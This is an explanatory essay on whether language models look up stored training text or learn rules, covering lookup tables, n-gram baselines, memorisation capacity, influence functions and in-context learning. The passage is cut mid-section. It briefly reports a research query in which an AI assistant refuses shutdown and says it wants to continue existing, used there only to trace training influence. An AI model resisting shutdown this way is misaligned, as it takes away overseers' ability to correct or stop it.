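# Do language models learn instructions from their training data, or only look up stored text?

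## What a lookup table is, and what would show that a model is more than one

A large language model is a computer program that produces answers, essays and working code by repeatedly computing which piece of text is likely to come next. Developers train it on a huge amount of text, much of which already contains questions with their answers and tasks with their solutions. The model could therefore produce a good answer in at least two ways. It may store pieces of its training text and return whichever fits best, or it may have learned rules that it can apply to cases nobody has written down, perhaps including rules that the training text stated but never demonstrated. The difference matters to anyone who writes rules for a model to follow in new situations or tests a model with questions that were already on the internet.

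### From training text to weights

A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For example, OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner, 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*). The prompt is the text the model receives when someone uses it. The program turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer contains many small units, which multiply their inputs x by weights w, add a constant b and apply a simple function f, giving f(w · x + b). Other parts of the layer carry information from one token's position to another. The numbers that pass between layers are the model's internal state. The last layer produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

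Pretraining sets the model's weights. The training program takes a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Finetuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of texts.

When training ends, only the weights remain, so the model has no archive to search, but the weights can still encode a text word for word. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes how Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that image-recognition networks can learn randomly assigned labels. Random labels follow no rule, so a network can only get them right by memorising them. Yet the same kinds of network generalise well when the labels are real, so showing that a network can memorise does not establish whether it memorised a given answer.

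### Exact lookup, fuzzy lookup and a learned rule

A lookup table matches an input to an entry and returns the output stored there, as *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026), a paper on machine consciousness, describes it. The table consists of pairs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on. Exact lookup returns yᵢ if the new input x equals xᵢ, and otherwise nothing. Fuzzy lookup always returns something, either the output of the entry with the highest similarity s(x, xᵢ) or a blend of the outputs of several similar entries, with the most weight on the closest. A learned rule computes y from features of x without consulting any entries. *Generalization or Memorization* (2025) likens a memorising language model to a "high-dimensional lookup table", meaning that the model retrieves training pairs and has not learned the process that generated them.

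Suppose a library fines its readers 20p for each day a book is late, and the training text contains three exchanges about these fines: 3 days late, 60p; 6 days late, £1.20; 10 days late, £2.00. Someone then asks for the fine on a book that is 12 days late. Exact lookup returns nothing. Fuzzy lookup takes the closest entry, 10 days, and returns £2.00. A program that has learned the rule returns £2.40.

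| Days late in the prompt | Exact lookup | Fuzzy lookup, nearest entry | Fuzzy lookup, blend of the two nearest | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | £2.00 | £2.00 | £2.00 | £2.00 |
| 4 | nothing | 60p | 80p | 80p |
| 12 | nothing | £2.00 | £1.80 | £2.40 |

(The blend weights each entry in inverse proportion to its distance from the prompt.)

In the row for 4 days, blending gets the fine right without any rule, because 4 lies between stored cases. So a correct answer to a prompt that never occurred in training is not by itself evidence against fuzzy lookup. The prompt has to be one for which blending and the rule give different answers.

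How much fuzzy lookup can explain also depends on the similarity measure s. If s only counts shared words, fuzzy lookup can explain little. But the Wolfram Institute's *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?* describes ChatGPT as doing something like a search for text that matches in meaning, and with a rich enough measure of meaning, lookup becomes hard to distinguish from using a rule. A measure that groups two prompts together exactly when the fining rule treats them alike already contains the rule. Anyone who explains a model's success by fuzzy lookup therefore needs to specify the similarity measure before seeing the results, because otherwise the explanation could fit any result.

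Language models do sometimes behave like a lookup table that returns the nearest stored entry. When researchers alter a famous brainteaser so that its logic becomes much simpler, models often give the answer to the familiar version, according to *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*. The essay adds that such errors may mostly be limited to problems similar to the memorised puzzle. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) also describes models that memorise in some small areas but generalise broadly, contrary to early theory, which predicted that a model with enough capacity would memorise instead of generalising.

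A network can also move from memorising to generalising. In what researchers call grokking, a network seems only to memorise its examples for a long stretch of training, then abruptly starts to get unseen cases right, usually while its internal complexity falls. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, take this as one of several signs that a single model can contain a hierarchy of mechanisms, from verbatim fragments to compact circuits that compute a rule. They think the useful question is which mechanism a model uses for a particular task. That seems right, and it means that evidence of memorisation on one task is only weak evidence of memorisation on another.

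### Why a literal table would be almost empty

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible prompts of 20 tokens. A training text of 10¹³ tokens has at most 10¹³ places where a 20-token stretch can begin, so a table that recorded what followed each stretch would have an entry for at most one in 10⁸¹ possible prompts. For scale, Millière and Buckner give 2 trillion training tokens for Meta's Llama 2 and 3.6 trillion for Google's PaLM 2, both from 2023. The Wolfram Institute piece makes the same argument with 40,000 common words. Even the possible three-word sequences number about 60 trillion, far more than the few hundred billion words in a crawl of the web.

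Nearly all of those 10⁹⁴ prompts are gibberish, so the figure exaggerates the gap. The psychologist George Miller put the number of grammatical 20-word sentences at about 10³⁰. Claude Shannon's estimate of roughly five bits of information per English word gives about the same number, since 20 words would carry 100 bits and 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰. Even so, 10¹³ tokens of text cover at most one in 10¹⁷ of these sentences.

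However, people often ask the same questions, and the table may well have an entry for a popular one. Researchers have built real tables from training text to find out how often this happens. The counting argument rules out exact lookup as a general explanation of sensible answers to arbitrary new prompts. It does not rule out fuzzy lookup, which returns something however sparse the table is.

The number of weights is a second limit. The largest Llama 2 has 70 billion weights, or one for every 29 tokens of its training text. At 16 bits per weight, it has little more than half a bit per token, while a typical token needs several bits even after good compression, going by Shannon's figures. The model therefore cannot have stored its whole training text verbatim, though it has room for a great many passages.

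### Block's conversation machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation from a stored table. A person could type only a finite number of different strings of sentences within an hour. A very large team of programmers records on tape every string that reads as a conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. When an interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the recorded strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The interrogator then types C, and the machine does the same with the strings that begin with A, B and C, and so on until the hour is up.

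Such a machine would pass an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and tries to tell machine from human. But Block held that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers had thought of every clever reply. He used the example to argue against defining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to anything said to it. If the machine has this capacity but is not intelligent, then intelligence also depends on internal processing.

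Philosophers now call the machine "Blockhead", and Millière and Buckner propose it as the null hypothesis for language models, the deflationary account that evidence must overturn. They think the evidence does overturn it, because models can blend patterns from their training data into new text. But conversation alone, however long, cannot logically rule out a lookup table. Hoel (2025) notes in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* that a table can implement any finite function. A model is such a function if its weights are fixed, its prompt length is limited and its random choice of tokens is held fixed, so every model has a possible table that gives the same output for each input.

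To fill in Hoel's table, somebody would have to run the model on every possible prompt, so the entries would come from the model and not from its training text. A table can copy the answers of a system that uses rules, so its existence is no evidence that the system is itself a table. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, makes a related argument against Block. An automatic procedure could convert a working computational model of a mind into a giant table, and it is far from obvious that the table would lack whatever mental states the original had. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues instead that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine counts against it, and that its internal processes are irrelevant. Neither objection bears on where a language model's answers come from, which is a question about mechanism and training data, not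 intelligence.

Block anticipated the objection that a lookup table for conversation would be too large to exist. He gives an estimate of some 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings for an hour's talk, more than there are particles in the universe. He replied that the machine need only be logically possible, since he was attacking a claim about a concept. That reply works for his argument, but it doesn't help someone who holds that an actual model is a table, because an actual model has to fit on actual hardware. McDermott finds around 10³⁶⁷ possible inputs for a single turn of at most 500 characters, made up mostly of common words. The observable universe has a volume of only about 10¹⁸⁵ in the smallest units that physicists use.

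Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, argues that a machine that memorises its replies could not fit in the universe if it had to handle long enough conversations. The storage it needs grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Shieber starts from an estimate that the universe can hold 10¹²⁰ bits and rounds it up to 10²⁰⁰. Even with that much storage, the machine could only handle conversations of up to log₂(10²⁰⁰), or about 670, bits. At one bit per character, that is some 140 words, less than a minute of speech. Random sampling can then test whether a system handles more conversations than such a machine could store. If the system replies sensibly to three quarters of 1,000 randomly chosen sequences, the chance that it could handle less than half of all sequences is around 1 in 10²⁷.

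A model's behaviour, together with a very weak assumption about its size, therefore rules out a complete lookup table, but not a smaller, more flexible mechanism such as fuzzy lookup over training text. Evidence against such a mechanism has to come from experiments in which researchers know what the model was trained on, and from the model's internals.

### Three senses of "learning an instruction"

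A user can write the Marrow Street rule into the prompt and ask about a book 12 days late. If the model replies £2.40, it has used the rule from the prompt, and its weights have not changed. Researchers call this in-context learning. The reply is not evidence that the model's training text mentioned the library.

The same reply also depends on a general habit of treating a question or command as something to act on. A model fresh from pretraining may lack this habit, and may continue a question about fines with four more questions, as if writing a worksheet. Developers instil the habit by finetuning the model on many instructions paired with good responses. The habit applies to instructions in general and contains no information about libraries.

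The third sense is the contested one. A model trains on a document that gives the Marrow Street rate, and is later asked about 12 days in a prompt that does not state the rate. The kind of text it trained on matters. "The Marrow Street library charges 20 pence a day" is a description, because it states the rule without showing anyone apply it. An exchange in which someone asks about 3 days and gets the answer 60p is a demonstration. A lookup table needs pairs of inputs and outputs, which demonstrations supply and descriptions do not. Success after training on descriptions alone is therefore hard to explain as lookup.

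Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) call this ability out-of-context reasoning. In *Taken out of context*, they tested for it by finetuning models on descriptions of fictitious chatbots. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, defines the term more broadly, as a model reaching a conclusion that takes non-trivial reasoning when that reasoning does not appear in the text before the conclusion.

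### Five tests and the explanations they exclude

| Test | In the library case | Rival explanation it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| No matching text in training | The question about 12 days occurs nowhere in the corpus, in any wording | The model copied a stored answer |
| No demonstrations | The corpus gives the rate but contains no worked Marrow Street fine | The model imitated or blended similar worked cases |
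| Combination of separate documents | One document says that Marrow Street charges what Quill Lane charges; another gives the Quill Lane rate | The model retrieved a single passage |
| Control model | An otherwise identical model trains without the document and gets the same question | The model guessed, from general knowledge or from hints in the prompt |
| Intervention on internal states | Researchers change the state that seems to carry the rate and watch the fines | The rate is present in the model but plays no part in the answer |

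It is hard to show that a corpus contains no matching text. Millière and Buckner point out in the second part of their survey that checks comparing strings of characters miss paraphrases. They cite evidence that GPT-4 had trained on solutions to problems from the programming contest Codeforces, because it did much worse on problems that were not in its training data. Experimenters can avoid much of this difficulty by inventing facts about, say, a library that does not exist, and finetuning the model on them.

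The ban on demonstrations covers only the rule being tested. Pretraining text surely contains many examples of fines from other libraries, and a model may have learned from them to multiply days by a rate. This doesn't undermine the experiment, because the claim is only that the sentence about Marrow Street changes what the model does, not that it teaches multiplication.

As an example of a question that tests whether a model can combine facts, Evans asks who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. The model has to connect her birth year, 1989, to that year's winner, Camilo José Cela, without writing out any steps. Somebody might already have published a text that pairs Swift with Cela. Evans concedes that researchers often do not know for sure whether a model has memorised a response, so they look for questions where memorisation seems very unlikely.

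A control model, trained without the relevant information, tests whether the model could have guessed the answer anyway. Berglund and colleagues specify in a footnote that using a document to help guess an answer counts only if the model would not have guessed the same without training on that document or on another with the same information. Twenty pence a day is a fairly ordinary fine, which a control model might guess by luck, so 37 pence would make a better experiment.

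Researchers can train a probe, a small separate classifier, to read some property off a model's internal state, but the probe's success shows only that the information is there. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, one might decode the word from the ripples, but the pond would still not represent the word. Changing the internal state goes further because it shows whether the model's output depends on that state. Beckmann and Queloz recount an example from Anthropic, whose researchers found a pattern in their model Claude 3 Sonnet that became active at mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages, and at pictures of it. When they forced the pattern to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge.

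That result establishes a cause but doesn't yet show that the model uses a rule, because changing an entry in a lookup table would also change the output. A better test is an intervention that should affect a rule and a set of stored entries differently. If a model computes Marrow Street fines from a daily rate, then changing its internal rate from 20 pence to 30 should raise the fine for 4 days to £1.20 and the fine for 12 days to £3.60. If the answers were stored separately, there would be no reason to expect them to rise together in proportion.

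## How much of a model's output can be traced to its training text

Exact lookup fails on most new prompts because almost no long prompt has occurred before. A table can avoid this problem by ignoring the beginning of the prompt. Even if "The fine for a book that is 12 days late is" never occurs in the corpus, "days late is" may well occur, and the table can return whatever usually followed it. Researchers have built tables like this from the same kind of text that language models train on. The accuracy of these tables gives a baseline for how much can be predicted from stored text alone.

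### Lookup tables built from real text

An n-gram is a run of n tokens. A classical n-gram model predicts the next token by counting what followed the previous n − 1 tokens in a corpus. The tables of counts grow so fast with n that developers usually stopped at 5. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, removed the limit by storing the corpus with a sorted index of every position in it, which lets a program find any string within milliseconds. The program looks for the longest ending of the prompt that occurs anywhere in the corpus, and gives each possible next token t the probability

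P(t) = count(ending followed by t) / count(ending).

The full index covers 5 trillion tokens, but for the accuracy tests Liu and colleagues used 360 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection, after removing documents that overlapped heavily with the test documents. On human-written text, the table gave more than half of the probability to the correct next token 47% of the time, compared with 29% for a 5-gram table. When the table could match at least the last 15 tokens of the preceding text, the figure rose above 75%. The table was good at finishing long words, stock phrases and names (such as "Trinity College" after the first few letters), but poor at recalling facts.

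Copying alone predicts nearly half the tokens of ordinary text, so a model's accuracy at next-token prediction is weak evidence that it has learned rules. However, the table and the models fail on different tokens. Where Llama 2 gave the correct token a very low probability, the table was still right more than 20% of the time. Combining the table's predictions with the models' reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by up to 73%. A model that already contained the table would have gained little from this.

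Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, compared n-gram rules with a model's predictions instead of with human text. The model had 160 million weights and was trained on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Each rule uses up to seven preceding tokens, and it keeps each token, drops it, or replaces it with a wildcard. After "the tired dog", for example, one rule counts what followed those exact words in the training text, and another counts what followed "the", any word, and "dog". For each prediction, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's.

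| Predictor | Compared with | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 5-gram table, 360 billion tokens | Human-written text | 29% |
| Longest match, 360 billion tokens | Human-written text | 47% |
| Longest match up to 7 tokens, TinyStories | Model's top prediction | 57% |
| Best of 378 rules, TinyStories | Model's top prediction | 79% |
| Best of Nguyen's rules, Wikipedia | Model's top prediction | 68% |

The 79% figure overstates the support for the lookup account, because Nguyen chose each rule after seeing what the model predicted. With 378 rules to choose from, some will agree by luck. The single rule of always taking the longest match agreed only 57% of the time, and what selects a better rule in the other cases still needs explaining. Nguyen calls the rules descriptions, not explanations, because an explanation would predict in advance which rule applies. A similarity measure specified only after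 seeing the results has the same problem. As training went on, the model also moved away from the simplest rules towards rules that use more of the context.

*Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) tested transformers, the type of network behind these models, on artificial languages with arbitrary next-symbol probabilities. These languages have no rule to find, so the ideal method is to count how often each symbol follows the ones before it. Plain counting did better than the transformers, which suggests that transformers don't naturally act as tables of these counts, known as n-gram tables.

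A similar index can trace individual responses. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a system that takes about 4.5 seconds per response to highlight passages that occur verbatim in the model's multi-trillion-token training data. Common phrases match many documents by chance, so the system keeps only the rarest matches. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), which follows most of the same steps, notes that OLMoTrace merges overlapping matches, so a long highlighted passage may not occur in full anywhere in the training data.

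Verbatim search can also miss real copying. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), OLMoTrace did poorly on code passages longer than 15 tokens when the variables had been renamed. Each new name breaks the match, and the short pieces that remain occur in many other programs.

### How many bits a model can store

Getting a model to output a passage from its training text does not prove that it memorised the passage. A model that gives the right value for 2¹⁰⁰ may have stored the number or worked it out. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, therefore define memorisation through compression. If a model gives a text x the probability p(x), a compression program using that model can encode x in about −log₂ p(x) bits. They compare the trained model with a reference model that stands for general knowledge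 of such text:

unintended memorisation of x = (bits needed with the reference model) − (bits needed with both models available).

In practice, the second term uses whichever model gives x the higher probability. Suppose encoding a passage takes 200 bits with the reference model and 50 with the trained model. The trained model has then memorised 150 bits of the passage. If encoding takes 50 bits with either model, the trained model has memorised nothing specific to the passage, even if it can recite it fluently. Information a model has about the general process behind the data counts as generalisation.

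To measure capacity, Morris and colleagues trained small models on random sequences, which have no patterns to generalise from. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. As the number of sequences grew, the total that a model memorised rose and then levelled off at around 3.5 to 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight. At 3.6 bits per weight, the largest Llama 2 could store about an eighth of a bit for each token of its training text. Its 16-bit weights could in principle hold about half a bit per token. The Llama 2 estimate is a long extrapolation, since the models in this experiment had at most 20 million weights.

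Other measurements come out lower:

- *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per weight, which Allen-Zhu and Li obtained with invented facts.
- *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applies the Morris method to random labels and gets about 0.8 bits in its own small transformers.
- *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) studies LoRA, a cheap form of finetuning that trains a small added set of weights and leaves the original ones fixed. It reports 2 bits per added weight in one model, as a lower bound.

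The differences are probably due in large part to the type of data and the length of training. They matter little here, because on any of these figures a large model can store only a small fraction of its corpus.

Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real web text largely memorised their data for as long as it fitted. Performance on unseen text got worse as the dataset approached the model's capacity, then improved quickly once the dataset exceeded it. One theory they offer is that a model with no room left to store passages separately has to share information between them, and so picks up general patterns. They call this shift to general patterns grokking, although here it comes with more data rather than longer training.

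The models trained on the largest datasets could still complete some training passages from the first 32 tokens. But they completed unseen passages about equally often, so Morris and colleagues attribute all of these successes to generalisation. This result depends on the careful removal of duplicates from the training data. Ordinary web text contains many copies of popular passages, and the average capacity per weight does not show which passages a model memorises.

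### Which answers follow the training counts

Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, looked at whether a model's answers follow the statistics of its training text, even when it copies no long passage. They took questions with their correct answers and paired each short phrase in the question with each short phrase in the answer. A separate program kept the pairs that were close in meaning. In translation, a pair might be a phrase and its equivalent in the other language. They then searched the Pile for documents that contained both phrases, however far apart, and calculated

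P(answer phrase | question phrase) = count(both in one document) / count(question phrase).

Wang and colleagues compared this with the probability the model gave the answer phrase, using Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated. They call the correlation "distributional memorization". They mainly used the Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile and have from 13 million to 12 billion weights.

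On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the correlation was above 0.35 for three-token phrases. There was no significant correlation on translation or on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, fell in between, and its correlation was generally stronger for knowledge questions than for reasoning questions. Larger models showed a higher correlation on trivia and a lower one on MMLU. In translation, they also produced more phrase pairs that never occurred together in a training document.

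The difference probably arises because trivia answers are arbitrary. No rule leads from a library's name to the year it opened, so the two must appear together in the training text, and the more often they do, the more likely the model is to give the right year. Translation reuses the same words and grammar in many combinations, so it matters less how often any one phrase appeared with its translation.

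Wang and colleagues define generalisation as the opposite of this correlation, so a model guessing at random would count as generalising. This seriously weakens the maths result, because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the problems. The translation result is more convincing, since the larger models could translate to some extent. Translation improved with the number of relevant phrase pairs in the corpus, so training data clearly helped, but the models' probabilities did not mirror the counts.

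A correlation with frequency also doesn't show whether a model learned a fact from the sentences that state it. To test this, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on Wikipedia in *Under the Influence*. They then trained a second model without the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact the first had learned, such as Warsaw and Poland. For rarer names, they also removed sentences that mentioned only one half. The first model ranked the right answer first for about 660 of the 3,221 facts that had reasonable support in Wikipedia. The second model lost 261 of these, but still ranked the right answer first for the other 400 or so.

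Some of those 400 may be due to alternative names that the filter missed. Others may be good guesses, since a model can learn which answers are common or draw on related facts. So even a correct factual answer does not guarantee that the model has stored a sentence stating it.

### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate how a model's output would change if training gave one document slightly more weight. At least in principle, they can connect an answer with a document that helped produce it but shares none of its phrases, which counting phrases cannot do.

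Suppose that training has found the weights θ that minimise the average loss, where loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. Now add a document z with a small extra weight ε. The best value of θ then shifts at the rate

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here ∇L(z), the gradient, lists how the loss on z changes with each of the model's weights. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, and measures how strongly the rest of the training data resists a shift in each direction. If f is the quantity of interest, usually the log-probability of a particular answer, the influence of z on f is

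I(z) = −∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

A positive influence means more weight on z makes the answer more probable. Adding one copy of z to a corpus of N documents corresponds to ε = 1/N.

A model with a single weight, θ, shows how the estimate works. Let the average loss be (θ − 3)², so that training settles at θ = 3, where H = 2. A new document has the loss (θ − 5)², whose gradient at θ = 3 is −4. The formula gives dθ/dε = −(1/2)(−4) = 2, so adding the document with ε = 0.01 should move the weight to 3.02. The exact minimum of the new total loss is at θ = 3.0198, so the estimate comes close without retraining.

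Real models don't meet the assumptions behind the formula. Developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and H may have no inverse. H is also far too large to compute. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) replaces H with a related matrix that always has an inverse, and approximates that matrix by treating the layers as independent.

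The result estimates how the finished model would shift if someone nudged it towards an extra document while a penalty kept its weights and outputs near their current values. It no longer estimates what would happen if someone retrained the model with that document. Grosse and colleagues expect the method to miss the formation of complex circuits during training and large reorganisations of a model's internal states. These would be the most useful changes to see when studying how a model learns a rule.

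### From shared phrases to shared procedures

Grosse and colleagues applied the method to models with between 810 million and 52 billion weights, and for most queries they searched at least 10 million training sequences. In one query, an AI assistant declines to be shut down and says it would like to continue existing. For the smallest model, the most influential texts shared short strings with this answer, such as "continue" and "existing", but were otherwise mostly unrelated to it. One was about the Anglican church in colonial America. For the largest model, the most influential text was a science-fiction scene in which a computer called Hal pleads with the crew to stay. The second was about a man struggling to survive in a desert. Grosse and colleagues saw the same shift from shared wording to shared themes in programming, mathematics and text in other languages.

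This is evidence against copying strings, but weaker evidence against fuzzy lookup, because a search by theme would return something like a story about a computer that doesn't want to be left alone. Grosse and colleagues also found that the influence was spread over many texts. In the eight queries they plotted, no text had an influence above 1, the level that would multiply the probability of the answer by about 2.7. They conclude that the models learned these answers from many examples together.

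As a check that the method can detect plain memorisation, the researchers tried six queries in which the model completes a famous passage, and the most influential training texts always contained that passage. However, the top text for the first line of *Anna Karenina* had an influence of only 0.009, presumably because the corpus has so many copies that each adds little. A model may therefore have memorised a passage even when no single document has much influence, so memorisation has to be identified from the content of the top texts.

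One result looks more like evidence of stored associations than of learned rules. Grosse and colleagues made up training sentences about Zorald Pfaff, first president of the Republic of Astrobia, and measured how much each one influenced a model's answer to a prompt asking for his name. Rewording a sentence made little difference as long as the name came last, but most of the influence disappeared when the name came first. This pattern is related to what researchers call the reversal curse.

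*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) used the same method to compare factual recall with reasoning. Two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights, each answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple maths questions that involved two-step arithmetic, finding the slope of a line or solving a linear equation. Ruis and colleagues then ranked 5 million pretraining documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, by their influence on each answer.

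For the factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For the maths questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. The count included answers whose steps were split across documents. For (7 − 4) × 7, one document containing 7 − 4 = 3 and another containing 3 × 7 = 21 would together have counted as the answer. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the sample also contained documents outside the top 500 that showed steps of the solution.

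For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included code or mathematics showing how to calculate a slope, such as a JavaScript function that computes (y2 − y1) / (x2 − x1). Documents that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence answers to slope questions with different numbers, but most pairs of factual questions showed no such correlation. To check whether similar wording explained the correlation between slope questions, Ruis and colleagues tried questions that looked alike but needed no reasoning, and the correlation mostly disappeared.

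One would expect this pattern if the models had learned a procedure and applied it to new numbers. A function that calculates slopes contains no answers for a model to blend. But many of the influential documents contained worked examples of similar calculations with other numbers, so the experiment cannot show how much the models learned from stated methods and how much from examples.

Ruis and colleagues searched only a sample of the pretraining data, and they discuss the rival explanation that the models depend on rare documents outside it. They think this is unlikely because the influential documents they found were so relevant, and because a model would hardly need rare documents to subtract and multiply small numbers. Their reply is reasonable for arithmetic, but less so for harder problems.

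Changing the training data would be a more direct test. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that models learn language, code and mathematics better if they first train on abstract, structured data. In that paper, "procedural" refers to this kind of data, not to explanations of how to do something. Still, the result suggests that a model can learn something reusable from text that contains none of the later answers.

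These findings depend on how reliable the influence scores are. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They attribute this to errors in approximating H and uncertainty about whether finetuning had converged. More fundamentally, they argue that a change in a model's weights need not correspond to a change in its behaviour. Sindlinger and colleagues also used their filtered corpora to test influence functions, with mixed results. On average, the scores were higher for the sentences that had taught the model a fact or a grammatical construction. But at most 35% of the ten top-ranked sentences for a fact mentioned both halves of it. In the Wikipedia model, two thirds mentioned only one half.

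If the same holds for larger models, Ruis and colleagues may have missed some sources of the factual answers, and perhaps some stored maths answers too. Their correlations are more reliable because they use the scores of all 5 million documents, not just the few that rank highest.

Retraining can avoid the approximation. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, trained five small models on Wikipedia and scored every sentence for its influence on 15 points of grammar. One was the preference for "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" over the same sentence with "herself". They set aside the sentences their filters identified as containing the construction being tested, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, and retrained the models from scratch.

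For every point of grammar and every model, removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The median difference was about 12 percentage points. Removing the sentences that shared the most vocabulary with the test lowered accuracy less. The influential sentences tended to share parts of the tested construction's structure, so the models had learned a grammatical pattern partly from sentences in which the full pattern never occurs. This is hard to describe as returning the nearest stored sentence, unless the similarity measure already represents the grammar. However, the models were small, and some of the largest drops were for constructions they had never learned well.

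### Proofs that nobody had written

In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows barely faster than n, staying below n^(1+ε) for any ε > 0 once n is large enough. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), the mathematician Noga Alon describes this as the common belief. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, a result the company announced on 20 May 2026. In *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*, Senger (2026) reports that Will Sawin soon gave an explicit version, with at least C·n^1.014114 pairs for some constant C. The best upper bound is still n^(4/3), from 1984.

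The model cannot have looked this proof up, because nobody had written it before. The existing texts most similar to the question mostly supported the opposite answer, so a system that returned the nearest stored conclusion would have repeated the conjecture. The proof's correctness matters as well as its novelty, because random strings of words are also new. A proof has to be right at every step, and a blend of several similar proofs will normally contain an error. A new and correct proof is therefore strong evidence that the model did not produce the whole argument by copying or simple blending.

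The proof is much weaker evidence about where its parts came from. The model may have memorised known theorems and standard techniques word for word and combined them. The proof also doesn't show how much came from search. A system that tries many arguments and discards those that fail needs less insight in each attempt. Tracing the parts would require access to the training text, which, as *OLMoTrace* notes, is often proprietary. And since mathematical writing is full of worked proofs, the model had plenty of demonstrations to learn from, so we can't tell whether it could have learned a technique from a description alone.

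## Learning a task from examples in the prompt

Experiments are easier to control with a prompt than with a training corpus, because the experimenter writes the whole prompt. If a prompt lists three fines from the invented Marrow Street library and the model then gives the right fine for a book that is 12 days late, it has almost certainly worked out the daily rate from those examples.

With other tasks, it is harder to tell whether the model learned from the examples. Suppose the prompt contains 16 film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", and the model labels the next review correctly. It may have learned from the examples which reviews get which label. But its pretraining text contained many film reviews, so it may have needed the examples only to recognise a familiar task. Both count as in-context learning, and researchers have tried to distinguish them by changing the labels.

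### Random and flipped labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave models 16 examples of a task, but replaced each label with one drawn at random from the same set of labels. A review that praised a film might be labeled "negative". They tested six language models of up to 175 billion weights on as many as 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions. Scores fell by between 0 and 5 percentage points for nearly all of the models, with an average drop of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

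Other changes lowered scores more. Using random English words as the labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. Replacing the example inputs with sentences from unrelated text lowered most models' scores by 3 to 16 points. When the prompt listed only inputs or only labels, the models did about as badly as with no examples. The models apparently used the examples to identify the possible answers, the kind of text to expect and the format of a reply, while the link between a review and its label came from pretraining. Min and colleagues conclude that if learning means picking up this link from the examples, the models did not learn new tasks from their prompts.

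That conclusion is too strong, because random labels cannot distinguish a model that ignores the examples from one that uses them but finds that they cancel out. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that "positive" has its usual meaning rather than that the two labels are swapped, and each example shifts the odds by a factor of 4 towards the meaning it fits. If eight of the 16 examples fit each meaning, the shifts cancel and the odds stay at 1,000 to 1. If all 16 have swapped labels, the odds shift by 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, and end up at about 4.3 million to 1 in favour of the swap. So random labels would have little effect even on an ideal learner, but it should follow consistently flipped ones.

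| Labels in the prompt | Model only recognises the task | Model only uses the examples | Model combines both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | High accuracy | High accuracy | High accuracy |
| Random | High accuracy | Chance | High accuracy |
| All flipped | High accuracy | Near zero | Below chance, if the examples outweigh pretraining |
| Arbitrary words (foo, bar) | Chance | High accuracy | High accuracy |

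(Accuracy counts the ordinary labels as correct, or in the last row the arbitrary word that stands for the right label.)

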